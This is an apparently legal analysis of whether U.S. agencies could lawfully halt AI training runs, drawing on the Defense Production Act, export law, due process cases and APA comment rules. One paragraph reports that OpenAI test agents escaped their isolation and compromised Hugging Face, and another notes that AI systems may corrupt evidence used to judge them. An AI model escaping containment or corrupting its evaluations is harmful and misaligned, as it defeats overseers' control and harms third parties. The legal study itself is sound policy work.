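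Past practice supports the developer's case. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to require companies to report on how they trained and tested their largest AI models, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). Even that drew objections, including an opinion piece in The Hill arguing that presidents had historically used the Act to give government orders priority or to finance production, while Biden was using it to regulate. A halt would go much further than a reporting duty, and would use a law meant to increase an industry's output to reduce it. Congress has also narrowed the Act, letting the powers to requisition property and to set prices and wages expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

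The Act may not always be in force, either. Most of its powers lapsed in October and November 2025, and the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* gave September 30, 2026 as their next expiry date. Trump invoked the Act on October 22 to expand petroleum capacity, as EconoTimes' *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Support U.S. Petroleum Capacity* (2026) reported, so his administration evidently considered it in force. A developer's lawyers would still check whether the powers were in force on the date of a halt order.

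Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act in June, but of the three laws, its text offers the weakest support for a halt to domestic training. Section 4812, in the U.S. Code's *War and National Defense* (2021), directs the president to control the "export, reexport, and in-country transfer" of items. Exports and reexports involve an item crossing a border or technology reaching a foreign person. The Act defines an in-country transfer as a change of use or user within a foreign country, so moving a model between two American data centers doesn't count. American engineers training a model in Texas are doing none of these things. Their colleagues with green cards are not "foreign persons" under the Act, so even a strict ban on access by foreign staff would still let many immigrants work on the model.

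The same section applies directly to some activities of Americans, which is the closest the Act comes to a power over training itself. Those activities must relate to nuclear explosive devices, missiles, chemical or biological weapons, plants for making chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects or foreign military intelligence services. Officials might argue that training a model able to design a pathogen relates to biological weapons. But the section covers activities relating to "specific" weapons, and a general-purpose model that could help with a pathogen could also help with ordinary tasks such as preparing a tax return. The argument would be much stronger against a company training a model on pathogen data in order to design weapons.

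Section 4811 adds that the government may use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", only to the extent necessary, and only to further all ten of the Act's listed policies, one of which is keeping American leadership in science and technology. Section 4817, which Lutnick cited in June, does not solve the problem, because it authorizes controls on the *export* of emerging technologies.

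One of Gorsuch's historical examples is a good match for a license requirement that works as a ban. Cahaba, Alabama, had the power to license liquor sales. It charged $1,000 for a license and jailed James Burnett when he would not pay his fine for selling without one. In 1857 a court sided with Burnett because the fee in effect banned the trade, and the power to license did not include the power to prohibit. A developer could make much the same argument against a license requirement that takes effect immediately, before anyone holds a license.

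### Replies on behalf of the agencies

The government could answer that one letter to one lab is not a major question. All five of the older cases involved an industry or most of the country. Mayer Brown offers a similarly narrow reading of the June letter, in which BIS was addressing the offensive abilities of particular models and not claiming jurisdiction over AI in general.

But courts tend to measure the power an agency claims, which may be much larger than its first use. Roberts described the tariff power as covering any product from any country at any rate, although Trump had exempted beef, coffee and much else. If the law lets Commerce stop one lab, it presumably lets Commerce stop every lab. Older cases also show that a small order can fail because the agency lacks clear authority. In *FTC v. Bunte Brothers* (1941), the Federal Trade Commission had ordered a single candy maker to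 end a sales practice inside Illinois. The Court held that the Commission needed a clear mandate to regulate local sales, and counted it against the Commission that it had gone so long without asserting that power. All six justices in the *Learning Resources* majority joined the passage that cites *Bunte* on that last point. The government might therefore lose even if it persuades a court that the halt order is not major.

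*Biden v. Missouri* (2022) is better for the government. On the same day that it blocked the vaccine rule for large employers, the Supreme Court allowed one for millions of health care workers. The statute did not mention vaccines, but it gave the health department a general power to protect patients in facilities that take federal money, and the department had long used that power to impose safety conditions. Kavanaugh relied on the case in his tariff dissent to argue that general words can support a major action. By analogy, general words might be enough for an agency with a long record of supervising AI developers, but no federal agency has such a record yet.

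The government's strongest argument against applying the doctrine is probably national security. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), a case about telephone subsidies, Kavanaugh wrote separately that the doctrine should not apply in national security or foreign policy cases because it "does not reflect ordinary congressional intent" there. He argued that Congress writes such laws broadly on purpose so that presidents can respond to unforeseen threats. No other justice joined that opinion, but Thomas and Alito joined him in the tariff case. Gorsuch also accepts that the doctrine may have less force where the president has constitutional powers of his own, as he does over the armed forces.

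These votes suggest that a halt order could reach the Supreme Court without a majority for applying the major questions doctrine to it. Three justices would exempt foreign affairs cases, and three others, including Kagan, saw no need for the doctrine even against worldwide tariffs. The government could still lose. Kagan's group ruled against the president on the text alone, and Kavanaugh would read national security statutes as written, which could limit an export statute to exports.

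It is also doubtful that stopping a domestic training run is a foreign affairs matter. Kavanaugh defended the tariffs partly by arguing that they did not apply to goods produced in America, as a model trained in Texas would be. The government would answer that its real concern was China. Gorsuch had already objected to this kind of reasoning, pointing out that climate change and the pandemic were also global threats and that the Court applied the doctrine in cases about both.

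The simplest reply is that Congress could remove most of the objection by passing a statute on halting AI models. Gorsuch, the doctrine's firmest defender on the Court, calls the doctrine "pro-Congress". The statute would not need particular wording. Gorsuch wrote in the tariff case that "tax on imported goods" would have served as well as "tariff". A law allowing an agency to order a developer to suspend the training or operation of a model would almost certainly be clear enough. A law that told an agency to promote safe AI might not be, given how the Court read "safe and healthful working conditions". Congress would also have to give the agency some standard to follow, because the Constitution does not let it delegate its lawmaking power without one. A developer could still bring free speech and due process claims.

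Gorsuch argues for making the government wait for such a law. If a court wrongly reads a statute to give a president some power, Congress can rarely take it back because the president will veto the bill, but if a court wrongly denies the power, Congress is free to grant it the next day. His argument assumes Congress can act in time. Kagan argued in her *West Virginia* dissent that members of Congress often don't know enough to regulate sensibly and can't easily anticipate changing circumstances, which is why they delegate in broad terms. A training run may take only a few months and could end before a committee agrees on a bill.

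## The view that emergency orders may take effect before any hearing

If a court found that an agency had the power to halt a model, the developer would probably object next that officials had used it without hearing the company first. The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to deprive anyone of property "without due process of law", which ordinarily means notice and some kind of hearing before the loss. But for more than a century the Supreme Court has let officials stop a danger first and hear the owner afterwards. A hearing takes time, and if the officials are right about the danger, the public is exposed to it until the hearing ends.

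These cases concern the owner's right to be heard. The public's right to comment on a new rule, and the good-cause exception to it, come from the APA and are a separate issue.

### Poultry, vitamins, strip mines and a bank president

On October 2, 1906, Chicago health inspectors went to a cold storage warehouse and demanded forty-seven barrels of poultry, which they said had gone bad and had to be destroyed. The company refused, saying that the poultry was sound and would keep for three months, which left plenty of time for a hearing. In *North American Cold Storage Co. v. City of Chicago* (1908), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the city did not have to hold a hearing before destroying the food. The justices reasoned that guarding the food in the meantime would cost money and might fail. An owner who had lost good poultry could get his hearing afterward by suing the inspectors, who would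 have to convince a jury that it had been unfit to eat.

A government lawyer could ask the same question about the weights of a dangerous model, which somebody could copy long before a hearing ended. But the owner's remedy would differ. The APA lets a court set aside a federal order but not award damages for it, so a developer wrongly halted for a month would probably have to bear most of the loss. The inspectors had also shut the entire warehouse, with about $2 million of goods in it, until the company gave up the barrels. The Court thought this "arbitrary and wholly indefensible", although the company's lawyer had chosen not to press the point. A developer could compare an order that closed its whole lab over one model to that shutdown.

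In *Ewing v. Mytinger & Casselberry, Inc.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the government could seize a product before giving its owner a hearing. The product was Nutrilite, a food supplement that nobody claimed was harmful. In 1948, federal officials objected to the salesmen's booklet, *How to Get Well and Stay Well*, an early version of which credited Nutrilite with curing or greatly helping dozens of ailments, including hay fever and deafness. Without a hearing, the officials found probable cause to believe that the booklet was misleading, and the government seized shipments eleven times in four months. Justice William O. Douglas accepted that such seizures can do irreparable damage to a business, but he wrote that where only property is at stake, it is enough that the owner gets a hearing and a judicial decision "at some stage".

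*Ewing* strongly favors the government, which won even though the product posed no physical danger. But each seizure came with a lawsuit that the Attorney General had to approve, so the company could defend itself in court from the start, whereas a halt letter comes with no lawsuit. Justice Robert Jackson dissented because the trial judges had found that the government filed its many suits to harass the company, over a product that had been sold for years with officials' knowledge. A developer on bad terms with the administration would quote his dissent, though it is not binding.

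The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Assn., Inc.* (1981) is the closest of the four cases to a halt order because it concerned orders to stop work. A 1977 statute required the Secretary of the Interior to stop a strip mine at once, in whole or in part, if a federal inspection found a violation that created an immediate danger to the public or threatened significant, imminent environmental harm. The operator could immediately ask the Secretary for temporary relief, and the Secretary had to answer within five days. If the Secretary refused, the operator could go to court.

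A federal district court in Virginia thought this procedure unconstitutional. It said so early in the litigation, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Virginia Surface Mining & Reclamation Ass'n v. Andrus*, and went further after trial. Inspectors had issued one company three stop orders that did not survive an appeal within the agency, and the company had lost a lot of money. The court found the criteria for stop orders too subjective, and it wanted the agency to answer appeals within 24 hours instead of five days.

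The Supreme Court reversed on both points. The statute defined the danger partly by whether a rational person would expose himself to it for as long as it took to fix, and the Court found this definition specific enough. The Court also treated the three overturned orders as evidence that the review procedure worked. This is probably the most useful part of the opinion for the government, because it means one mistaken halt does not make the whole procedure unconstitutional.

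The Court also relied on the absence of any evidence that the Secretary would miss the five-day deadline. A few years later, the Secretary missed it after Mullins Coal, which had to stop mining because it failed to correct an unstable landslide, asked for temporary relief. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Mullins Coal Co. v. Clark* (1985), a district court held that it was futile for the company to continue with the agency because the Secretary had not responded. The Environmental Law Reporter also records that, less than three months later, the Fourth Circuit held that the company had to finish the agency's review before going to court. A short statutory deadline therefore does not guarantee a developer a quick answer.

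The last case, *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), concerned a person, the president of a small Iowa bank. In December 1986 a grand jury indicted Mallen for making false statements to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits. The FDIC suspended him the next month without a hearing. He requested one four days after he received the order, and the FDIC scheduled it for 19 days after his request. By statute, he might have had to wait up to 90 days for a decision. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously found even 90 days acceptable in most such cases. It held that how long the government can delay depends on how important the private interest is, how much the delay harms it, why the government is delaying, and how likely the first decision is to be wrong.

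Justice John Paul Stevens put the most weight on the likelihood of error. An independent grand jury had already found probable cause to believe Mallen had committed a felony, so the suspension was unlikely to be baseless. In 1997 the U.S. Supreme Court cited *Mallen* when it let a state suspend a tenured public employee without pay before any hearing.

Stevens had to distinguish *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), which may suit a developer better. A state had suspended a horse trainer for 15 days after one of his horses raced with drugs in its system. The Court agreed that the state could suspend him before a hearing, but the hearing had to follow "without appreciable delay" because he was as likely as not to serve the whole suspension before the state had to prove anything. The June order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, well within the 90 days allowed in *Mallen*, but a hearing on the banker's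 schedule would have come just after the order ended. A developer would argue that most of the harm from a halt also comes in the first few weeks, and that no grand jury had looked at its model.

### Existing powers to stop first

Agencies in almost every regulated field can issue stop orders without going to a judge, and Perez notes that courts review the orders only afterwards. Six of these powers give a fair idea of the range.

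| Power | Trigger | Who decides | How long it lasts | Deadline for review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation emergency order | An emergency affecting air safety that needs immediate action | Head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Until the FAA lifts it | For a suspended certificate, a separate safety board rules within 5 days on whether there was an emergency, if asked within 48 hours, and within 60 days on the appeal |
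| Mine withdrawal order | Imminent danger found on inspection | Federal mine inspector | Until an inspector finds the danger gone | The operator has 30 days to apply; a review commission must offer a prompt hearing, but has no fixed date for its decision |
| Strip-mine cessation order | A violation that creates immediate danger to the public or imminent environmental harm | Secretary of the Interior, through inspectors | Until the operator fixes the problem, but only 30 days without a public hearing near the site | 5 days for a request for temporary relief |
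| Clean Air Act emergency order | Pollution that presents an imminent and substantial danger, when a lawsuit is not practicable | Head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | 60 days, or longer if the EPA sues within that time | None fixed |
| Suspension of a registration to handle controlled drugs | Imminent danger to public health or safety | Attorney General, through the Drug Enforcement Administration | Until the case about the registration ends, including any appeal in court | None fixed, but the case has to start at the same time |
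| Immediately effective nuclear license order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was willful | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Until the commission or its hearing officers lift it | None fixed, but a licensee can ask hearing officers at once to suspend the immediate effect |

How long an emergency order can last varies a great deal. Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA must go to court to keep an order in force for more than 60 days. The FAA has no such limit, and its grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted from March 2019 to November 2020. That order took effect at once, and aircraft already in the air could fly only to their next planned landing. Perez recounts that the FAA issued it within days of the second crash, before anyone had established the cause, yet was still the last of the world's main aviation regulators to act. Airlines had to make specified corrections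 before they could fly the planes again.

Under workplace safety law, by contrast, an inspector from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration who finds an imminent danger in a factory cannot close it. The inspector can warn the employer and the workers and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal district court for an order. The judge can grant a temporary restraining order without notice to the employer, but for no more than five days. So Congress has sometimes thought a court fast enough even when workers' lives are at risk. A developer could reasonably argue that a judge who can decide whether to stop a chemical plant can also decide whether to stop a data center. The government would answer that Congress made the opposite choice for planes and mines, and that the Constitution allows either.

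None of these statutes authorizes a halt to AI training. Each covers a particular subject. The EPA could shut down the gas turbines that power a data center if their fumes endangered the neighbors, which might stop a training run, but it could not do so out of concern about the model itself. The drug and nuclear powers apply to registrations or licenses that companies already hold, and no federal agency licenses AI developers. California suspended Cruise's permit and took its driverless taxis off the road in October 2023 after one dragged a pedestrian, but companies that train frontier models have no comparable permit to suspend.

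The Supreme Court cases settle when the hearing has to happen once a legislature has given officials the power to act, so they do not supply the missing power either. In all four, a legislature had also decided that the danger justified acting before a hearing, and the justices deferred to that judgment. Douglas wrote in *Ewing* that the decision was "for Congress, not for us". With AI, an agency would be making the judgment itself. Commerce could reply that Congress made a similar choice for exports when it exempted most export controls from the APA, but that reply is weaker for a domestic training run, which the export statute hardly covers.

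The statutes are therefore good evidence that Congress could lawfully give an agency an emergency power over AI. But they also support developers' argument that it has not yet done so. Because Congress evidently knows how to write an emergency stop power, a judge may question why officials are relying on an export law for one.

### Weighing the interests in a halted training run

When no earlier case settles how much process is due, courts use a balance from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Eldridge had received Social Security disability benefits since 1968, and the question before the U.S. Supreme Court was whether the government had to hold an evidentiary hearing before it cut them off. The Court held that it did not. A court has to consider three things:

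- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and how much more procedure would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra procedure.

Applying this balance to a halted training run means arguing by analogy.

The developer's interest is large but mostly financial, and the developer is less sympathetic than the disabled man who lost his case even though he had been left without his benefits. A startup with money for only one training run has a better case, because a two-month halt might put it out of business. The developer has rights in its equipment and contracts, which the order would stop it from using, though the government might argue that nobody has a property right in a model that does not exist yet.

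The risk of a mistake is the developer's best argument. An inspector can examine a barrel of poultry or a mine, but officials who want to stop a training run have only tests of earlier models, perhaps some tests of a half-trained one, and a forecast. A quick exchange of evidence might help. In the June episode, a day spent testing rival models before the order took effect might have shown that they could find the same software flaws. The developer also knows who has access to the weights and how to stop the run without losing work. It has an obvious interest in making its model look safe, but officials could check much of what it told them.

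A little more procedure would probably help a lot. The agency could tell the developer what it fears, show it the test results, and allow a day for a written answer. This falls well short of a trial-type hearing, but even the suspended bank president in *Mallen* could not insist on one. The justices held that officials do not always have to hear live witnesses.

How much a day's delay would harm the public depends on the danger officials are trying to prevent. If they expect a model to become dangerous when it finishes training in the spring, they can usually wait for a hearing in January, but if someone is stealing the weights, they can't wait even for a hearing that afternoon.

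An incident in July 2026 is the best evidence that a model can do harm outside the lab before its release. During an internal test of hacking ability at OpenAI, about 1,200 AI agents meant to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and got out onto the internet. About 700 of them compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Nobody would expect the government to hold a hearing during such an attack. But as Perez relates, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until four days later. During those four days, even officials with adequate emergency powers might not have known whom to order to stop.

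In a case like that, a court would very likely let the halt take effect before a hearing, provided that one followed within days. The developer would naturally propose the five-day reply in *Hodel* as the benchmark, and the government would prefer the 90 days in *Mallen*. If the government is forecasting danger from a run with months to go, its reason for acting before a hearing is much weaker. That reason might still be enough if giving notice would create a risk, for example that an employee might copy the weights before the order arrived.

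### Secret evidence and disputed tests

A hearing is of little use to a developer that does not know what it must answer. The leading case on this is the D.C. Circuit's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Inv. in U.S.* (2014). Ralls, a foreign-owned company, had bought several American companies developing wind farms. A government committee that reviews foreign investments found a national security risk, and the president ordered Ralls to sell. The statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, but Crowell & Moring's *Appeals Court Finds Foreign Investor Due More Process Than CFIUS Provided* (2014) explains that the bar did not block a constitutional claim about how he reached it.

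Ralls won on that claim. Justia's *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investments* (2014) summarizes the holding that the order had deprived the company of property without due process, and that Ralls should get the unclassified evidence behind it and a chance to respond. The court sent the case back so that Ralls could receive that process, but did not return its wind farms.

*Ralls* would have given Anthropic a strong argument against the June order, because the company says the government offered only verbal evidence. Researchers at Amazon, a private company, wrote the report on the jailbreak, so much of it was presumably unclassified and Commerce could have handed it over. In Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, a federal judge found in 2026 that the company had been denied notice, which suggests that courts take such arguments seriously even when officials invoke security.

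*Ralls* has two weaknesses as a precedent for developers. The case did not involve an emergency measured in hours, so the government could argue that in a real emergency it may provide the evidence just after the order. The ruling also does not require the government to provide classified information, as Morgan Lewis' *DC Circuit Decision in Ralls Corp. v. CFIUS May Provide a Peek* points out. If a future halt rested on the National Security Agency's classified measurements of models' hacking abilities, the developer might see the other evidence but not those measurements.

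Even when all the evidence is available, the two sides may disagree about what it means. Engineers set the shutdown thresholds for a chemical plant in advance, in technical standards, and an inspector can read a gauge. For AI agents, Perez finds that the developer largely judges for itself when the evidence justifies a stop, and that the system may corrupt that evidence. The test the Court approved in *Hodel*, whether a rational person would expose himself to the danger, is little help with a training run, because many rational people work near one every day and experts disagree about whether they should worry.

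This does not necessarily make an AI halt unconstitutional. In *Hodel* the Court noted that it had upheld summary action under looser wording than the mining statute's, such as "dangerous to health". But a looser standard makes it more important that someone outside the agency's chain of command has checked the facts, as a grand jury had in *Mallen*. CAISI is the obvious candidate to do this for AI, but it belongs to the same department that issued the June order.

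Officials would also have to connect the evidence to the company they were stopping. After the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge in Louisiana blocked what he called a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters", because the department had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. A halt on all large training runs after one lab's accident would face the same criticism, while an order against a single tested model would be easier to defend. The department then withdrew the drilling moratorium and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but the Fifth Circuit reversed him because his injunction had covered only the first order.

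## Whether the agency must first ask for public comment

The Constitution may entitle a halted developer to a hearing, but it does not give anyone a right to comment on the halt beforehand. That right comes from section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which applies to rules but not orders. A developer that wants a comment period must therefore show that the halt is a rule and that no exception applies.

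A rule sets policy for the future, and an order decides a particular matter. The APA's definitions of the two overlap, because almost any command to one company has future effect. In practice, courts look at what the agency was deciding. In *United States v. Florida East Coast Railway* (1973), the Supreme Court distinguished proceedings that set general standards from those that settle disputed facts about particular parties.

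### A letter, a threshold, and a threshold applied to one run

This section assumes that Congress has given an agency power over AI training. No court has classified such an agency's commands, so the cases below apply only by analogy.

The agency might send one developer a letter telling it to suspend its current run because a half-trained version of the model broke into a well-defended test network. A court would most likely call the letter an order, which needs no comment period, because it decides something about one company from facts about one model. Comment is useful when officials are choosing a policy for many people whose circumstances they don't know. Since the public knows nothing about this half-trained model, the protection goes instead to the developer, who does know about it, through the hearing that due process may require.

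Suppose the agency forbids all developers to train models above a set amount of computation without permission. This is clearly a rule, since it names no particular developer and governs future training runs. It needs a comment period unless an exception applies. Outsiders would have a lot to contribute, for example on whether a smaller run with better methods would produce an equally dangerous model. A limit based on capabilities would also be a rule, and the comments would probably be about the tests used to measure those capabilities.

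If the agency finds that a developer's run exceeds a limit that already went through public comment, it can order the run to stop without a second round of comment. The agency has to prove that the run exceeds the limit, and the developer can dispute the measurement. The developer can usually also challenge the limit itself once the agency enforces it.

The order is much weaker if the limit appears only in a guidance document. Section 553 exempts general statements of policy from comment because they do not bind anyone. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. FPC* (1974), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that an agency applying such a statement must defend each decision as if it had never issued the statement. The agency would have to show that the halted run was dangerous, not just that it exceeded the limit.

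Classification also affects how a halt ends. The APA treats amending or repealing a rule as rulemaking, so an agency would ordinarily have to take comments again before relaxing a threshold set by rule. Commerce imposed its June restriction on Anthropic's models by letter, however, and could lift it the same way.

### When a series of letters becomes a rule

The Supreme Court held in *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1947) that the choice between issuing a general rule and proceeding case by case lies mainly with the agency. A developer who argues that a halt order required public comment must therefore show that the order is in effect a general rule, not just that the agency could have written one.

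*NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* (1969) is the classic example. In an earlier case, the National Labor Relations Board had announced that employers must give unions a list of workers before an election, but it applied the requirement only to future elections, not to the employers in that case. Six justices thought the Board had made a rule without following the APA. Wyman-Gordon still had to hand over its list, because four of the six held that the Board's separate order to that company was valid on its own. A developer could likewise convince a court that an agency adopted its general policy improperly and still be bound by its own halt order.

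A letter from an agency can also be a rule that requires public comment. In *Iowa League of Cities v. EPA* (2013), the Eighth Circuit considered two letters that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had sent to a senator about how cities could treat sewage. The court found that the letters bound the cities in practice, and it vacated both because EPA had not first asked for public comment.

No fixed number of halt letters would make them a rule. A developer's lawyers would look for identical wording, few facts about the particular model, and signs that officials were applying an unpublished standard. They could cite an administration official's statement in June that any model at the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration first. If each lab then received the same letter on reaching that level, a court might well conclude that the agency was applying a capability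 threshold. The agency could avoid most of this risk by testing each model and explaining each decision separately, which would also improve the decisions.

### Suspending a license

A developer with a license would have some further protection. Under section 558(c) of the APA, before an agency can suspend or withdraw a license, it must give the holder written notice of the facts and a chance to comply. The agency can skip both steps if the holder acted willfully, or if "public health, interest, or safety" requires it, so section 558(c) would not delay a halt much in a real emergency.

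Few developers could use section 558 today, since no federal agency licenses AI training. The APA defines a license broadly enough to include any form of permission, so a trusted partner that Commerce allowed to use Mythos 5 in late June might have called that permission a license. But the export statute also exempts Commerce from section 558. Commerce did not suspend a license when it imposed a new license requirement on June 12, because the company had never had one.

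### How often agencies skip comment, and on what grounds

If the halt is a rule, the U.S. Code lets the agency skip public comment when it finds "for good cause" that comment would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include that finding and a brief statement of its reasons in the rule.

Agencies often issue rules without first asking for public comment. The Congressional Research Service cites a Government Accountability Office study of rules issued from 2003 to 2010. Agencies published about 35% of major rules (mostly those with an annual economic effect of $100 million or more) and 44% of other rules without first proposing them. Among these unproposed rules, agencies relied on good cause for 77% of the major ones and 61% of the others. Agencies therefore claimed good cause to skip the proposal stage for roughly 27% of all rules in each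 group.

These figures show only what agencies attempt, since most rules are never challenged in court. Many of the rules in the study were surely routine, but a limit on AI training would attract a lawsuit within days, and courts have repeatedly held that the good cause exception is narrow. Before 2024 the appeals courts disagreed about how much to defer to an agency's finding of good cause. The Congressional Research Service thinks *Loper Bright* probably settled the matter, so that judges decide for themselves what good cause means but review the agency's facts and policy judgments more deferentially.

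The "unnecessary" ground for skipping public comment would not help an agency impose a training limit. Courts confine it to minor or mechanical changes of little interest to the public, and they reject it when the public has meaningful objections. The agency would rely on the other two grounds, which courts rarely distinguish. Both depend on whether waiting for comments would do real harm.

### Evidence of urgency in four cases

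In the D.C. Circuit's *Tarek H. Jifry and Maan H. Zarie v. Federal Aviation Administration* (2004), two Saudi pilots challenged rules under which the aviation agency automatically suspended a pilot's certificate once the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) named him as a security threat. The two agencies had issued the rules in January 2003 without first asking for public comment. According to the companion case on vLex, they said that comment would delay their ability to keep dangerous people from holding certificates. Their evidence of urgency was essentially the September 11 attacks and the risk of another attack using aircraft. The court accepted their claim even though sixteen months had passed since the attacks.

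The government also won *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), by a 5–4 vote. The health department had skipped public comment on its vaccine rule for health care workers so that the rule would be in force before the winter flu season. The Supreme Court found this reason specific enough because the department had concluded that acting before winter would significantly reduce infections, hospitalizations and deaths. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that the department had regulated first and planned to listen later.

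In *Mack Trucks v. EPA* (2012), the claimed emergency was one company's trouble in meeting a pollution limit. Most truck-engine makers had met EPA's limit on nitrogen oxides with one technology. Navistar chose another, which failed, and stayed in business by using saved emission credits. In late 2011 it told EPA that the credits would not last through the next model year, according to the D.C. Circuit (2013). On January 31, 2012, EPA allowed the sale of engines over the limit for a penalty of $1,919 each, according to Jenner & Block's *D.C. Circuit Vacates U.S. EPA Interim Final NOx Rule* (2012). Competitors that had paid for the working technology sued. The court found that EPA met none of the grounds for good cause to skip public comment and vacated the rule, according to Justia's *Mack Trucks, Inc., et al. v. EPA* (2012). Nearly every new regulation is a hardship for some manufacturer,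 so accepting EPA's argument would have let agencies skip comment almost every time.

The last case, *Sorenson Communications v. FCC* (2014), concerned a fund that pays for captioned telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Use of the service was growing fast, and the Federal Communications Commission changed the rules without asking for public comment because it feared for the fund. The D.C. Circuit thought the rate of spending was a cause for concern but "hardly a crisis". The judges did not rule out that a financial emergency could justify skipping comment in another case, but they wanted evidence of one, and the commission had given them little more than an assertion.

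A government lawyer would compare an AI halt to *Jifry*, where the danger was grave and hard to quantify. But the rules in *Jifry* took certificates from people whom officials had individually named as threats, while a training limit would stop labs that nobody had found to be dangerous. A developer would prefer *Sorenson*, where a worrying trend was not enough to justify skipping public comment. AI capabilities are rising quickly, but test scores show only a trend, and the agency would still have to say what was likely to happen during the months it would spend on comments.

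### What a record on AI danger would need

When an agency claims good cause to skip public comment, courts ask for specific evidence that waiting for comments would cause harm. Evidence that advanced AI is dangerous does not establish this by itself. An agency could have excellent evidence that some future model will help people make biological weapons and still lack good cause, if no lab is likely to train that model before a comment period could end.

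To support a limit on the whole industry, the record would therefore need to describe what the labs are about to do. Training schedules would help, as would tests of partly trained models and an explanation of why the usual safeguards would fail. The agency would also have to explain why a letter to the one lab near the limit would not be enough. The voluntary framework that President Trump set up in June gives officials early access to some finished models, but this access is only limited help in forecasting training runs still under way.

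Past accidents help persuade courts to let an agency skip public comment. The Ninth Circuit let the Federal Aviation Administration do so for safety rules on Hawaiian tour helicopters after seven fatal accidents in nine months. The July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is one incident, and it occurred during a test of hacking ability. It would be good evidence for an emergency rule on how labs isolate such tests, but weaker evidence for an emergency limit on the size of training runs, because a smaller model in a badly isolated test might do the same.

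Officials might argue instead that publishing a proposal first would make things worse, because labs would rush to start large runs before the limit took effect. Courts accepted a version of this argument in the 1970s, when advance notice of a price freeze could have set off a rush to raise prices. But in *Tennessee Gas Pipeline Co. v. FERC* (1992), the D.C. Circuit rejected a claim that pipeline developers would hurry to build before stricter permit rules took effect. The court reasoned that construction takes planning, while prices can change overnight, and that the agency had no evidence that developers would or could speed up.

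A large training run is closer to a pipeline in this respect, because a lab can't build a new data center in sixty days. It could, however, move chips from other work or release a finished model early. An agency could also remove much of the incentive to rush by proposing a limit that would cover runs already under way.

A rule's temporary nature, a tight statutory deadline or a shortage of staff does not establish good cause by itself, but some of these reasons may be enough together. In *Petry v. Block* (1984), the D.C. Circuit accepted the combination of a tight deadline and a staff shortage, where Congress had given three full-time employees many complicated rules to write in a short time. A small AI office might succeed with the same argument, but only if Congress had set it a deadline.

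### Emergencies that the agency let develop

An agency that delays acting on a problem has trouble calling it an emergency. Courts have rejected claims of good cause where agencies waited six to eight months before acting and, in one case about parachuting near an airport, where the agency waited two years. In *Biden v. Missouri*, however, the health department spent two months preparing a 73-page rule, and the Supreme Court did not count that time against it.

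If an agency issued a training limit in December 2026 and cited the July attack, it would be acting about five months after the attack, a delay somewhere between those in these examples. Officials would have a stronger case with newer evidence, such as a test showing that the latest models could do something earlier ones could not. A developer would reply that the government had anticipated the threat and had already decided in June how to measure models' hacking abilities. The judge's response would probably depend on whether the agency had used the time to gather evidence or had done nothing.

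The agency could also hold a short comment period, because the APA sets no minimum length. If officials say they can't wait three months, a judge will probably ask why they didn't take comments for two weeks. But the period must give the public a meaningful chance to comment. In 2012 the Fourth Circuit found ten days too short for a change to the rules on foreign farm workers, partly because the Labor Department had refused to consider comments on the rules' substance.

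### The separate 30-day wait

The 30-day wait before a rule takes effect has its own good cause exception, in section 553(d)(3), which is often easier to meet than the exception for skipping comment. Some courts weigh the need for immediate action against fairness to the people who have to adjust, without asking whether the wait would be impracticable. The Ninth Circuit has found good cause to skip the 30 days in a case where it found no good cause to skip comment.

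An agency that violates only this requirement faces minor consequences. Two appeals courts have treated the rule as ineffective for the missing 30 days and let it take effect afterward. That delay could still give a developer in the last month of a training run enough time to finish.

### Military and foreign affairs functions

Section 553 does not apply to any part of a rule that involves a military or foreign affairs function, so an agency can skip public comment on that part without showing an emergency. In March 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio declared that all federal efforts to control the movement of people, goods, services, data and technology across the border are a foreign affairs function. His view does not bind the courts. The Second and Ninth Circuits have asked whether a comment period would provoke "definitely undesirable international consequences", and in 2018 the Ninth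 Circuit declined to apply the exemption to an asylum rule because the government had not explained how taking comments would harm its negotiations.

A limit on foreign access to models could qualify under Rubio's reading, but a limit on American engineers training a model in Texas involves no movement across the border. The military exemption would also be hard to apply to that limit. In *Independent Guard Association v. O'Leary* (1995), the Ninth Circuit refused to apply the exemption to rules for civilian contract guards at a nuclear test site. If guarding a nuclear test site is not necessarily a military function, training a commercial model probably isn't either, although a run that the Pentagon had paid for might be different.

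### The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips

An agency that wants to regulate first and take comments later usually issues an interim final rule. The rule binds at once, and the agency invites comments and typically promises to replace it with a final version. The GAO study found that interim final rules made up about 15% of major rules. According to an analysis that the Congressional Research Service cites, agencies issued no replacement for 69% of interim final rules under President Obama and 82% in President Trump's first term.

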